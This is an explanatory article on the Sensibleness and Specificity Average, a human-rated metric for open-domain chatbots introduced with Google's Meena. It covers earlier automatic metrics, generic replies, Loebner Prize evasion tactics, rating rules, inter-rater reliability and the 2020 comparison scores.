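# Sensibleness and Specificity Average: a human evaluation metric for open-domain chatbots

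## What problem was SSA designed to solve?

The Sensibleness and Specificity Average (SSA) is a score for chatbots that people can talk to about anything. Human raters mark whether each of a chatbot's replies makes sense in context and, if it does, whether it is specific to that context. SSA is the mean of the percentages of replies marked sensible and specific. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, alongside Meena, a chatbot they had built at Google. The automatic scores then in use barely agreed with human opinion, and a program could do well in the best-known human test, the Turing test, while avoiding most of the questions.

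A closed-domain chatbot responds to keywords or recognised requests to complete a task, such as booking a restaurant table, and an evaluator can check whether the customer got the table. An open-domain chatbot has no such task to check. Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues (2018) make this contrast in *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems* when describing the Alexa Prize, an Amazon competition in which university teams built chatbots for social conversation. Amazon asked users to rate, from one to five stars, how they felt about speaking with the chatbot again. The ratings varied widely for a five-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The average also seemed to depend on what people had in mind when rating. It was about 3 across all users, but 2.4 among a group Amazon had recruited to rate how engaging the conversations were.

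### Comparing a reply with a reference answer

Researchers who wanted to score chatbots without paying human raters borrowed BLEU, a standard metric in machine translation. It measures how much a system's output overlaps with a reference text written by a person. The calculation starts with the share of single words in the output that also occur in the reference, then the share of two-word sequences, and so on up to a chosen length, usually four. BLEU combines these shares in a geometric mean and applies a penalty if the output is too short. METEOR also counts synonyms, shared word stems and paraphrases as matches. ROUGE comes from text summarisation, and the version usually used for chatbots is based on the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps.

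All of this assumes that a good output resembles the reference. That is reasonable for translation, because the source sentence determines most of what a translation can contain, but a chat message puts few limits on the reply. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of someone who suggests going to see a movie. In the reference reply, the other person refuses because they hate that stuff and want to do something active. A model's reply, "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!", is just as good, but it shares no words with the reference, so its BLEU score is zero.

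To find out how much this matters in practice, Liu and colleagues compared the automatic scores with human judgment. They took 20 conversation openings from Twitter and 20 from a corpus of technical help for the Ubuntu operating system. For each opening they collected five replies: one drawn at random from elsewhere in the data, three from different dialogue models, and one newly written by a person. Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated every reply from 1 (not appropriate or sensible) to 5 (very reasonable). After dropping two volunteers who hardly agreed with the rest, the researchers correlated each reply's average human rating with its automatic scores. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a metric ranked the replies in the same order as the volunteers did, and 0 would mean that the two orders were unrelated.

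| Compared with human ratings | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, sequences up to two words | 0.358 | 0.038 |
| BLEU, sequences up to four words | 0.342 | 0.122 |
| METEOR | 0.189 | 0.063 |
| ROUGE | 0.124 | 0.054 |
| One half of the raters against the other half | 0.948 | 0.955 |

On the Ubuntu data, none of these metrics had a correlation distinguishable from zero. On Twitter, only BLEU did, and the figure for four-word BLEU overstates how well it works. Almost no reply shared a four-word sequence with its reference, so only four replies scored above a billionth. The remaining correlation came from a smoothing constant that gives slight credit for shorter matches. Liu and colleagues also tried metrics that compare word meanings using vectors. These did no better than BLEU on Twitter, and their correlations on Ubuntu were also indistinguishable from zero.

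The study was small, with a hundred replies per dataset and one reference per opening. More references might help somewhat, though Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which standard BLEU still did not correlate strongly with human judgment when several were available. The bottom row of the table seems more important for what came later. Two randomly chosen halves of the volunteers ranked the replies in nearly the same order, so their collective judgment was stable and could be measured by averaging over enough people.

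### Replies that fit every message

Human ratings also have a weakness, which is easiest to see in how neural chatbots behaved at the time. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) trained a model on 20 million pairs of consecutive film subtitles and looked at which replies it ranked as most probable. The top reply to "What are you doing?", "what is your name?" and "How old are you?" was "I don't know." For the question about a name, that reply had an average log-probability of −0.91, compared with −1.55 for "My name is Robert" (nearer zero is more probable). The model's list also included sensible, informative answers, but much further down.

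Li and colleagues attribute this partly to frequency. About 0.45% of the sentences in their subtitle data contain "I don't know", a large share for one phrase in such a varied collection. Real answers to a question about someone's name are spread over many names, each of them rare, while the evasive answer is always the same and also suits other questions. A model trained to make the observed replies as probable as possible will therefore tend to favour the evasive answer. *Neural Conversation Models and How to Rein Them in* (2023), a survey of such failures, attributes the problem to the training objective, which treats only one next token (a unit of text) as correct, much as BLEU assumes a single correct reference.

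The remedy that Li and colleagues tried is useful for understanding SSA, because it puts the missing quality into a formula. They scored a candidate reply $T$ to a message $S$ by

$$\log p(T \mid S) - \lambda \log p(T)$$

where $p(T \mid S)$ is the probability of the reply given the message, $p(T)$ is its probability regardless of the message, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. "I don't know" loses by this rule, since it is probable whatever anyone has just asked. In tests on Twitter data, a variant of the rule raised the number of distinct two-word sequences, as a share of all the words generated, from 0.107 to 0.270.

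Raters who judge only whether a reply is acceptable don't penalize vague answers such as "I don't know," which are rarely wrong. A developer who tunes a chatbot to please these raters could end up with one that is safe but very dull, and the ratings would not show the dullness.

### Contests that rewarded evasion

The obvious alternative was the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge converses by text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The Loebner Prize made this a regular contest from 1991. Shieber (1994), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, describes the first one, at which he was a referee. Ten judges from the general public conversed with six programs and two people, each on a declared topic. The winning program's topic was "whimsical conversation", and five of the ten judges took it for a human. Many of its replies repeated the judge's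 sentences with the pronouns changed, often ungrammatically. Shieber points out that a program whose topic is whimsy cannot really fail, because the judge expects nonsensical replies. He named the trick after PARRY, an earlier program that simulated a paranoid patient. Unresponsive answers are normal for such patients, and psychiatrists could not tell PARRY from real ones.

Later criticism of the Loebner contest was similar. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern found the transcripts full of puns, jokes, quotations and emotional outbursts, with almost no direct answers to questions, and thought five minutes far too short for a judge to get past them. In *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating*, Hutchens (1997) describes building an entry for the 1996 contest in a month to show that the contest was badly designed. When the program found no stored reply and could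 not generate a passable one, it drew on hundreds of templates to turn the judge's sentence into a non sequitur.

Adiwardana and colleagues mention these contests as a reason for SSA, writing that entrants often try to escape detection by being strategically vague. They cite Venkatesh and colleagues, who actually argue that if plausibility is all that counts, developers have little incentive to do the harder work of finding something interesting to say. Venkatesh and colleagues add that a judge should evaluate the conversation, not try to make the machine reveal itself. Accounts from the contests support the charge of evasion, but "vague" does not quite describe it. Hutchens reports a finding by Thomas Whalen, a former winner, that judges tolerated non sequiturs much better than "I don't know". A score that is hard to cheat would have to catch both. Raters who check whether a reply makes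 sense should reject most non sequiturs, and a separate check for specificity catches "I don't know".

Much better chatbots have since passed the Turing test, but the test still doesn't measure how good a chatbot is to talk to. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), participants in five-minute, three-party tests picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona. They picked GPT-4o, used as a baseline, 21% of the time and ELIZA, a keyword program from the 1960s, 23% of the time, though hardly anyone would say ELIZA is as good to talk to as GPT-4o.

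### Meena and its perplexity

Meena's developers wanted to find out whether one large neural network, trained only on conversations, could outperform chatbots that people had assembled by hand from rules, stored replies and dialogue managers. The network had 2.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which they said made it the largest model of its kind at the time. They trained it on 40 billion words of public social media conversation to predict each message, token by token, from up to seven earlier turns in the same thread.

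A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes text. It can be a character, a word or something in between; Meena had a vocabulary of about 8,000 subwords, which are frequent fragments of words and some whole words. Given a context $x$ and the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole text $y_1, \dots, y_N$ is the product of these, and perplexity is the inverse of their geometric mean:

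$$\text{perplexity} = \left( \prod_{k=1}^{N} p(y_k \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{k-1}) \right)^{-1/N} = \exp\left( -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \ln p(y_k \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{k-1}) \right)$$

If a model gives the three tokens of a reply probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, their product is 0.001, the cube root of that is 0.1, and the perplexity is 10. The minimum perplexity is 1, which a model reaches by giving every correct token a probability of 1. A model that always gave 8,000 subwords equal probability would have a perplexity of 8,000. The sum on the right, with its minus sign and the division by $N$, is the cross-entropy loss that developers minimise in training, so they are already trying to lower perplexity when they train a model in the usual way.

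The best version of Meena had a perplexity of 10.2 on conversations held back from training. This is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely subwords at each step, although some steps in real text are much more predictable than others. The figure is meaningful only for Meena's subword vocabulary. Its 40 billion words of training text came to 61 billion subword tokens, or about 1.5 per word. If the test text splits in the same proportion, a perplexity of 10.2 per subword corresponds to roughly 35 per word.

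Perplexity takes almost no effort to compute. Adiwardana and colleagues relied on it for day-to-day development and reported that it correlated closely with SSA. However, it could not replace human raters, because it measures how well a model predicts text a person wrote, without evaluating the chatbot's own replies. It is also undefined for chatbots that pick stored replies or follow hand-written rules, which is one reason Liu and colleagues left it out of their earlier comparison. Google wanted to compare Meena with several chatbots of these kinds.

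### What the new score had to do

Human evaluation was the remaining option, but *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020), the announcement on Google's research blog, describes the existing questionnaires as complex and says that reviewers did not agree consistently when using them. The Meena team wanted questions that crowdworkers, people whom researchers pay for small labelling tasks, could understand without training. They ran several rounds of pilot studies before testing any chatbot and settled on two yes/no questions. According to Adiwardana and colleagues, further questions added no information, and more subjective ones lowered the agreement between raters.

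SSA also had to make it hard for a chatbot to score well with bland replies. GenericBot, a program built to demonstrate this problem, answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Raters judged 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot from Microsoft with 762 million parameters. Sensibleness alone would therefore rank GenericBot higher. On specificity, GenericBot scored 0% and DialoGPT 39%.

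SSA also had to work on any chatbot, regardless of how it was built. Its raters judge single replies, so they need only the text of a conversation. XiaoIce, a Chinese chatbot, had no public API, and the team used the free website for Mitsuku, a frequent Loebner Prize winner. Google volunteers therefore chatted with both through their public web apps, and crowdworkers labelled the transcripts.

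## How are replies judged and turned into a score?

An SSA rater reads part of a conversation and the reply that followed, then answers at most two yes/no questions about that reply. The rater does not judge the conversation as a whole.

### Does the reply make sense?

Adiwardana and colleagues told raters to use common sense to judge whether the reply was completely reasonable in context. If anything seemed confusing, illogical, out of context or factually wrong, raters were to mark the reply as not making sense.

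This one question covers several kinds of failure, including self-contradiction. In one of the test conversations, a speaker says that he mostly likes science fiction films, and the other asks for his favourite. "I love Back to the Future" passes, but "I don't like movies" fails because it contradicts what he said earlier, even though it would be a good answer if he had just been asked whether he liked movies.

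A single fault should also be enough to fail a long reply. In one published chat, a person asks Meena to imagine a black bird flying indoors in a huge empty office. Meena asks what kind of bird it is, whether it is friendly, how big it is, how big the office is, and whether it is indoors or outdoors. The researchers call the last question not sensible because the person had already answered it. A rater gives the whole message one label, so the other four questions, though reasonable, don't make up for the last.

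The fullest version of the rater instructions is in an appendix to *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022), which describes a chatbot that Google built after Meena. The two questions are worded nearly the same as for Meena, so Meena's raters probably worked from similar instructions. LaMDA's raters had to choose "does not make sense" whenever they were in doubt. They also had to assume that the context they saw was everything the two speakers had ever said to each other. Otherwise a rater could excuse an odd reply by imagining an earlier exchange. For example, when someone asked Cleverbot, an online chatbot by Rollo Carpenter, why it wanted a six-pack, it replied "I have already told you that," although nothing in the context showed that it had.

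Factual errors are harder to catch with this question. For LaMDA, Google measured factual support separately and told the raters for that measure to check every claim with a search tool. The sensibleness instructions mention only common sense, so an error probably counts against a chatbot only if the rater recognises it. Meena told one person that it lived in southern Arizona, "so there's plenty of surfing to be had." A rater who doesn't know that Arizona has no coast might mark this reply as sensible.

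### Is the reply specific?

Raters answer the second question, whether a reply is specific, only if they have marked the reply as sensible. In the instructions' example, one speaker says "I love tennis." The reply "That's nice" should be marked as not specific because it would fit dozens of other conversations. "Me too, I can't get enough of Roger Federer!" is specific because it relates closely to what the first speaker said. LaMDA's raters were told to mark a reply as not specific if it seemed at all generic. As with the first question, they were also told to answer no if they were unsure, so doubt on either question lowers the score.

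A reply can count as specific without saying much. Thoppilan and colleagues give the example of a user who loves Eurovision. "Me too" fails on specificity, but "Me too. I love Eurovision songs" passes, even though the second sentence adds almost no information. This suggests that a chatbot could gain some specificity just by repeating the name of the topic.

Adiwardana and colleagues wrote nine conversation openings and published several chatbots' replies to them, with the labels given by Google's raters. When one speaker guesses that the other is a fan of *Game of Thrones*, Meena's reply, "Yeah, I'm reading the books at the moment", counts as sensible and specific. Cleverbot's "No." is sensible but not specific. Asked for its favourite island, Cleverbot answered "Daniel I like frites", which was labelled not sensible, so the raters did not go on to judge whether it was specific.

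Some of the other labels are surprising. Cleverbot answered "You know nothing, Jon Snow!" with "Am not jon snow", which counts as not specific although it would fit very few other conversations. When someone assured DialoGPT that it doesn't look nerdy, it replied "Oh thank goodness". That counts as specific, even though many other conversations could include it. Whether a reply is specific is a matter of judgment, and raters agreed about it less often than about whether a reply made sense.

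Specificity also has a narrower meaning in SSA than in ordinary speech. In another of the nine conversations, DialoGPT calls Fiji awesome and then says that Fiji and Oceania are more popular. The reply is about Fiji, which the other speaker had just mentioned, but it contradicts itself. Raters found that it made no sense, so it also counts as not specific. A chatbot's published specificity is therefore the percentage of all its replies that are both sensible and specific, which may be well below the percentage that stay on topic.

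### From labels to a percentage

Let $S$ be the percentage of replies that raters judge sensible and $P$ the percentage they judge specific. Then

$$\text{SSA} = \frac{S + P}{2}$$

Both percentages have the same denominator, which is every reply under evaluation, including the nonsensical ones. For a single reply $i$, write $s_i = 1$ if it is sensible and $p_i = 1$ if it is specific, and 0 otherwise. Over $n$ replies, the formula becomes

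$$\text{SSA} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{s_i + p_i}{2}$$

A reply that makes no sense cannot count as specific, so $p_i$ is never larger than $s_i$. The two yes/no questions therefore give each reply one of three scores: 0 if it makes no sense, 0.5 if it is sensible but generic, and 1 if it is sensible and specific. SSA is the average of these scores.

It also follows that $P$ cannot exceed $S$, which puts limits on the score:

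$$\frac{S}{2} \le \text{SSA} \le S$$

A chatbot's SSA ranges from half its sensibleness score, if all its sensible replies are generic, to its full sensibleness score, if all of them are specific.

The nine published conversations are enough to work through the calculation. The table shows Meena without the filters that Google added later.

| Replies to nine openings | No sense (0) | Sensible, generic (0.5) | Sensible, specific (1) | S | P | SSA |
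|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meena | 0 | 1 | 8 | 100% | 89% | 94% |
| DialoGPT | 3 | 1 | 5 | 67% | 56% | 61% |
| Cleverbot | 5 | 3 | 1 | 44% | 11% | 28% |
| GenericBot | 5 | 4 | 0 | 44% | 0% | 22% |

These figures only illustrate the method, because nine replies are far too few to measure a chatbot. Meena's score on the full set of openings was much lower, at 72%.

When several raters label the same reply, their votes must be combined. Thoppilan and colleagues had five crowdworkers label each reply and counted it as sensible if at least three said yes, with the same threshold for specificity. A rater who said the reply didn't make sense also counted as a "no" on specificity. Suppose two raters think a reply makes no sense, one finds it sensible but generic, and two find it sensible and specific. The reply passes on sensibleness with three votes but fails on specificity with two, even though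 two of the three raters who answered the specificity question said yes. It is therefore hard for a reply to count as specific when raters are split on whether it makes sense. The limits on SSA still hold, because everyone who votes for specificity has also voted for sensibleness.

### What a generic reply is worth

GenericBot, which only says "I don't know" or "ok", is a useful check on the formula. Because 70% of its replies are sensible and none are specific, its SSA is half of 70%, or 35%. This is the lowest score possible for a chatbot with that level of sensibleness.

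Even such safe replies failed 30% of the time, and the nine published conversations show how this can happen. Raters accepted "I don't know" as an answer to the question about a favourite island. They rejected it in a longer version of the conversation, where the speaker has already chosen Fiji and is asked what is nice about it, presumably because someone who picks Fiji should be able to say why. They also rejected "ok" as a response to "You know nothing, Jon Snow!"

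GenericBot's replies were 30% nonsense and 70% generic, while DialoGPT's were 38% nonsense, 23% generic and 39% specific. DialoGPT's specific replies raise its score more than the extra nonsense lowers it, so it reaches an SSA of 51%, 16 points ahead of GenericBot. Adiwardana and colleagues consider this a much fairer ranking than one based on sensibleness alone.

The ranking depends on counting a generic reply as half as good as a specific one. The researchers describe this as a simple average and do not argue for equal weights. A stricter evaluator could report $P$ alone, which counts only replies that are both sensible and specific, and GenericBot would then score zero. But people often say "ok" and "that's nice" too, so it seems reasonable to give such replies some credit.

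Equal weighting does make risky replies attractive. Suppose that a chatbot can choose between a generic reply that makes sense with probability $g$ and a more detailed one that makes sense with probability $q$ and is specific whenever it does. The generic reply is worth $g/2$ on average and the detailed one is worth $q$, so the detailed reply is the better choice whenever

$$q > \frac{g}{2}$$

If the generic reply always makes sense, the detailed one needs to make sense only half the time to break even. If the generic reply makes sense only as often as GenericBot's, with $g = 0.70$, the break-even point falls to 35%. A chatbot that alternates between sensible, specific replies and gibberish therefore gets the same SSA, 50%, as one whose replies are always sensible but generic. Many people would strongly prefer one to the other, so sensibleness and specificity are worth looking at separately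 as well as averaged.

### Fixed openings

Adiwardana and colleagues collected replies for rating in two ways. In static evaluation, every chatbot responds to the same 1,477 conversation openings, which they named the Mini-Turing Benchmark (MTB). Raters answer the usual two questions and, despite the benchmark's name, don't have to guess whether a reply came from a machine.

To build the MTB, the Google team began with 315 single messages, such as "How are you?" The sources included transcripts of the Loebner Prize from 2014 to 2018 and questions that Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le had used in 2015 to test an early neural chatbot. The team then extended the single messages into longer conversations, adding 500 openings of two turns and 662 of three, where a turn is one message from one speaker. In the 2015 test, according to lecture slides from the University of Toronto, four judges compared the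 neural chatbot's answers to 200 questions with Cleverbot's. They preferred the neural chatbot on 97 questions and Cleverbot on 60, and tied or disagreed on the rest.

The chatbot replies as whichever speaker is due to talk next. In a three-turn opening, such as the conversation about science fiction films, that speaker has already said something, so the chatbot has to stay consistent with words that someone else wrote for it. Other openings ask about personality more directly. One is "Do you like cats?", to which either yes or no would presumably be acceptable.

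Five crowdworkers labelled each reply, so a full static evaluation of one chatbot required 7,385 answers to the first question, plus an answer to the second whenever a rater judged the reply sensible. The team also had crowdworkers write replies to the openings, which gave a human score to compare with the chatbots' scores.

Because every chatbot responds to the same messages, a developer can compare their replies side by side and see where one fails and another succeeds. The developer can also change a model and rerun the test without worrying that people brought up easier topics the second time.

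The disadvantage is that the result depends on what the openings contain. Adiwardana and colleagues describe theirs as mostly social conversation and the kind of thing judges ask in a Turing test, including likes and dislikes, hobbies, feelings, pleasantries and basic knowledge. The MTB has no deeper factual questions (such as how fast a cheetah runs), no arithmetic (such as one plus one) and no puzzles written to be easy for people and hard for machines, so a chatbot could fail at all of these without lowering its score.

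The 1,477 openings are also less varied than 1,477 independent ones would be, because the two- and three-turn openings build on the shorter ones. On average, there are almost five openings for each of the 315 original messages. A chatbot that is good at talking about films may therefore benefit several times from one original message about them.

Finally, the chatbot never has to continue a conversation after its own mistakes, because it writes only one reply to each opening. The openings are at most three turns long and were mostly written by people who were making sense.

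### Free conversation

Interactive evaluation is meant to fill some of these gaps. A crowdworker chats with the chatbot about anything they like and labels whether each of its replies is sensible and whether it is specific. The chatbot always opens with "Hi!" Each conversation must last 14 to 28 turns, with at least seven from the chatbot. The plan was to collect 100 conversations per model, which guarantees at least 700 labelled replies.

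The team collected 300 conversations with DialoGPT, containing 2,660 labelled replies, but only 195 with Cleverbot, containing 1,751, because of technical problems with Cleverbot's programming interface. Both averaged about nine replies per conversation, much closer to the minimum of seven than the maximum of 14. Adiwardana and Luong report 1,600 to 2,400 turns from about 100 conversations per chatbot, which is consistent with this average if they counted both speakers' messages.

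The procedure differed slightly for the volunteers' chats with Mitsuku and XiaoIce. The volunteer said "Hi!" first, and five independent crowdworkers later voted on each reply. Conversations between two people, which the team collected to estimate human performance, went through the same kind of vote. Both speakers in these conversations knew they were talking to a person. People who know they are talking to a chatbot sometimes say strange things to test it, although the researchers gave no one an incentive to do so.

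Crowdworkers know from the start that they are talking to an experimental chatbot, so unlike judges in the Turing test, they do not have to guess whether they are talking to a human or a machine. Adiwardana and colleagues compare this method with that of Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), whose judges also chatted freely with chatbots but rated each conversation as a whole for quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy. In interactive SSA, crowdworkers judge one reply at a time.

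Longer conversations expose repetition that fixed openings cannot, because Meena writes only one message per opening. In about a third of the interactive conversations with the plain version of Meena, it began to repeat itself towards the end. In one, it said that it would love to go to Japan, then said so again when the person asked whether it was lying. The team added a rule that discards a candidate reply if it shares a long sequence of words with an earlier turn. Interactive SSA rose from 74% for the plain version to 79% for the final version, but the final version also had a filter for offensive replies, so the rule may not account for the whole increase.

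In free conversation, a chatbot can also influence what it is tested on. Meena and DialoGPT scored about the same in both settings, but Cleverbot rose from 44% on the fixed openings to 56% in free chats, mostly because its specificity rose from 28% to 45%. Adiwardana and colleagues suggest that Cleverbot may have steered people towards topics it could handle, and that greetings and goodbyes, which it handles well, make up a significant share of a short conversation. In a chat with nine labelled replies, one greeting and one goodbye would account for more than a fifth of the score.

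Steering a conversation is arguably a skill, since people do it all the time, so a good score for it seems fair. But credit for saying hello and goodbye is mostly a side effect of ending the test so early, and the published averages don't separate the two.

Interactive scores are also harder to use for diagnosis. Each chatbot has different conversations, so there are no matching replies to compare, and a difference in scores may partly reflect what people chose to talk about. The researchers acknowledge that even 28 turns may be too few to get into a deep topic or test a chatbot's long-term memory.

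### Why only two questions?

Adiwardana and colleagues publish no figures from the pilot studies behind the two questions and don't list the questions they rejected, so it is hard to know how widely they searched. They put sensibleness first because it is more concrete and basic, while specificity is more subjective. For LaMDA, Google later added a third question, whether a reply is interesting, which likewise comes after the other two.

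The team wanted SSA to stand in for human-likeness, so they checked it against the simpler approach of asking whether a reply seems human. In a separate static evaluation, crowdworkers judged whether each reply looked like something a person might say in that context. Across several chatbots and a set of human replies, the $R^2$ between SSA and human-likeness was 0.96, meaning that a straight-line relationship between the two accounted for 96% of the variation in either one.

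I would expect a high figure here, because the same kind of rater was reading the same kind of reply. Sensibleness alone had an $R^2$ of 0.99 with human-likeness, and specificity alone had 0.89. With so few chatbots, the gap between SSA's 0.96 and the 0.99 for sensibleness may not mean much, but there is no sign that the specificity question helps to predict which replies people find human. That makes sense, because "I don't know" is a very human thing to say. The researchers prefer SSA to a direct question about human-likeness partly because it penalises boring replies. They also consider it more objective and easier for crowdworkers to understand.

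## How reliable are the ratings, and can the published scores be compared?

Google's raters often disagreed about individual replies, but Meena's average score hardly changed when Google repeated the test. SSA therefore seems consistent enough to compare two chatbots tested the same way. However, Google did not use the same procedure for all the chatbots it ranked in 2020, or for the people whose score of 86% served as the human benchmark.

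### Agreement on single replies

Across static tests of Meena models, Adiwardana and colleagues report average agreement between raters of 76% on sensibleness and 66% on specificity. They don't define agreement, but it is presumably the share of rater pairs that gave a reply the same label. Five raters form ten pairs, so if four answer yes and one answers no, six pairs agree, or 60%. By that measure, agreement would average 76% if raters were unanimous on two replies in five and split four to one on the rest.

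These percentages look better than they are, because raters sometimes agree by luck. Two raters who each answer yes 70% of the time without reading anything would still agree 58% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, describes it as a coefficient for agreement among observers, raters or measuring instruments, which researchers first used to analyse the content of texts. Its general form is

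$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement observed and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. *krippendorffsalpha*, a paper about software for the calculation, gives both as averages over pairs of ratings. For yes/no labels, $D_o$ is the share of pairs that differ when both labels belong to the same reply. $D_e$ is the share that differ when the pairs come from the whole pool of labels, regardless of which replies they belong to. If a share $p$ of all labels are yes, $D_e$ is very close to $2p(1-p)$.

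Alpha is 1 if raters always agree and 0 if they disagree as often as chance predicts. It is negative if they disagree even more often than that. For Meena's sensibleness, agreement of 76% leaves an observed disagreement of 0.24. The published alpha is 0.42, which fits a test in which about 71% of the labels were yes:

$$D_e \approx 2 \times 0.71 \times 0.29 \approx 0.412 \qquad \alpha \approx 1 - \frac{0.24}{0.412} \approx 0.42$$

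The table gives the agreement figures for Meena and XiaoIce. Native Mandarin speakers labelled XiaoIce's replies. The last column follows from the other two, assuming that agreement means the share of pairs that match.

| Labels | Agreement | Alpha | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meena, sensibleness (static) | 76% | 0.42 | 59% |
| Meena, specificity (static) | 66% | 0.30 | 51% |
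| XiaoIce, sensibleness (interactive) | 77% | 0.54 | 50% |
| XiaoIce, specificity (interactive) | 81% | 0.40 | 68% |

Raters agreed more often about the specificity of XiaoIce's replies than about their sensibleness, but alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, is lower for specificity. Few of the replies counted as specific, and two people who nearly always answer no will usually agree by chance. After the correction, specificity is the less reliable judgment for both chatbots.

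Adiwardana and colleagues describe the agreement in XiaoIce's figures as fairly strong, which seems generous. A common rule of thumb in content analysis is to rely on labels only if alpha is at least 0.8, and to draw only tentative conclusions if it is between about 0.67 and 0.8. By that standard, one person's label is weak evidence of whether a particular reply is specific. The researchers' better defence is that their final results always average many labels.

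### Stability of the average

Disagreement about single replies matters much less for an average, because over 1,477 replies one rater's harsh labels tend to cancel out another's lenient ones. To check how much the score varied, Google tested Meena (base), the version with the lowest perplexity, seven times on the fixed openings (static) and seven times in free conversation (interactive). Meena generates its replies partly at random, so each test produced a new set. The standard deviation of SSA was 2 percentage points across the static tests and 1 point across the interactive ones.

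As a rough guide based on these figures, if two chatbots each have one interactive test, a gap of more than about 3 points is unlikely to be chance. In static tests, the gap needs to be nearly 6 points. A developer who changes a model and gains 2 points on the MTB should probably run the test again before concluding that the change helped.

Two points is actually a little more than random sampling should produce. If a chatbot scores 72% and the 1,477 replies are independent of one another, the standard error of its SSA can be at most

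$$\sqrt{\frac{0.72 \times 0.28}{1477}} \approx 0.012$$

or 1.2 points. Some of the rest may come from the raters, since a test that happens to attract stricter workers will give lower scores throughout. Adiwardana and colleagues don't say whether the same people took part each time. Seven tests are also too few to pin down a standard deviation, so the figures of 2 and 1 are weak evidence that free conversation gives a steadier score than fixed openings.

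The researchers report less about how much the other chatbots' scores vary. DialoGPT's interactive SSA had a margin of 3 points either way, and its specificity had a margin of 4. Cleverbot's SSA had a standard deviation of 1 point across two sessions. The researchers give no such figures for Mitsuku, XiaoIce or the human conversations.

The researchers also had four Google volunteers, all native Mandarin speakers, label 25 of XiaoIce's conversations without knowing the crowdworkers' results. XiaoIce's SSA was 36% from the volunteers, compared with 31% from the crowdworkers on the full set, and it would rank last with either score. Most of the difference came from sensibleness, which was 53% from the volunteers and 45% from the crowdworkers. The 25 conversations contained only 247 replies, and the researchers don't report the crowdworkers' scores for those replies, so the volunteers may have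 been more lenient or may just have received better conversations.

None of this shows that SSA measures the right thing. Repeating a test reduces random errors, but not errors that all the raters share. One of Meena's replies was that it could surf in southern Arizona. Five raters who didn't know the geography might all have marked this as sensible, and a new group with the same gap in its knowledge would have given the same label. Krippendorff distinguishes the reproducibility of labels, which alpha usually measures, from their accuracy relative to a trusted standard. SSA has no such standard, since there is no set of replies whose correct labels everyone accepts.

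### The 2020 scores

The scores that most people quote come from Google's comparison of chatbots in free conversation. Meena (base) is the trained network alone, and Meena (full) adds filters and a better-tuned method of choosing replies.

| Interactive test | Sensible | Specific | SSA | Share of sensible replies that were specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 75% | 86% | 77% |
| Meena (full) | 79–100% | 58–79% | 79% | at least 58% |
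| Meena (base) | 72–100% | 44–72% | 72% | at least 44% |
| Mitsuku | 72% | 40% | 56% | 56% |
| Cleverbot | 68% | 45% | 56% | 66% |
| DialoGPT | 57% | 39% | 48% | 68% |
| XiaoIce | 45% | 17% | 31% | 38% |

Adiwardana and colleagues plot Meena's two component scores in charts but give numbers only for the averages. The ranges in the table follow from the limits on SSA. An SSA of 79% requires at least 79% of replies to be sensible and, even if all of them are, at least 58% to be specific. That minimum for specificity is well above Cleverbot's 45%, so Meena (full) beat all four rivals on both components.

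The last column divides specificity by sensibleness, which gives the share of sensible replies that were also specific. For DialoGPT this share was 68%, higher than for Mitsuku, Cleverbot or XiaoIce. Adiwardana and colleagues write that DialoGPT does poorly on specificity and seems to prefer brief, generic replies, but its specificity is low mainly because 43% of its replies made no sense and so could not count as specific. More than half of XiaoIce's replies made no sense, and most of the sensible ones were generic.

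Mitsuku and Cleverbot have the same SSA, which surprised people who knew them. One post in the forum discussion *Improving the Turing Test to make better chatbots* (infurl, LOCKSUIT and others, January 2020) objected to the tie because Cleverbot gives so many generic answers, such as "yes". But raters marked Cleverbot's replies as specific more often than Mitsuku's. In *A chatbot 30% better than Mitsuku*, a discussion on another forum, one commenter thought that making sense should be a prerequisite and not half of an average. SSA already requires a reply to be sensible before it can count as specific, so ranking the chatbots by specificity alone would fully apply the commenter's principle. That ranking would put Cleverbot 5 points ahead of Mitsuku.

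### One label or five votes

The interactive scores came from two kinds of rater. Crowdworkers labelled their own chats with DialoGPT, Cleverbot and Meena. For the chats that volunteers had with Mitsuku, XiaoIce and one another, five outside raters decided each label by majority vote.

In their announcement, Adiwardana and Luong instead write that Google crowdsourced the conversations with all the chatbots, including Mitsuku and XiaoIce. The paper's account is probably the correct one, since it is more detailed and gives the numbers of volunteers. But Adiwardana and colleagues don't mention a vote for the chats that crowdworkers held, or say how many labels each reply in those chats received. Presumably each received one, from the person in the conversation.

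Counting votes can change a score even if no rater changes their mind. Suppose that each rater independently answers yes to a reply with probability 0.8. A single label is then yes 80% of the time. The probability that at least three of five raters answer yes is

$$10(0.8)^3(0.2)^2 + 5(0.8)^4(0.2) + (0.8)^5 \approx 0.94$$

so the majority says yes 94% of the time. It works the other way for replies that most raters reject. If each rater answers yes 40% of the time, the majority does so only 32% of the time. Majority voting pushes percentages away from 50%, in whichever direction they already lean.

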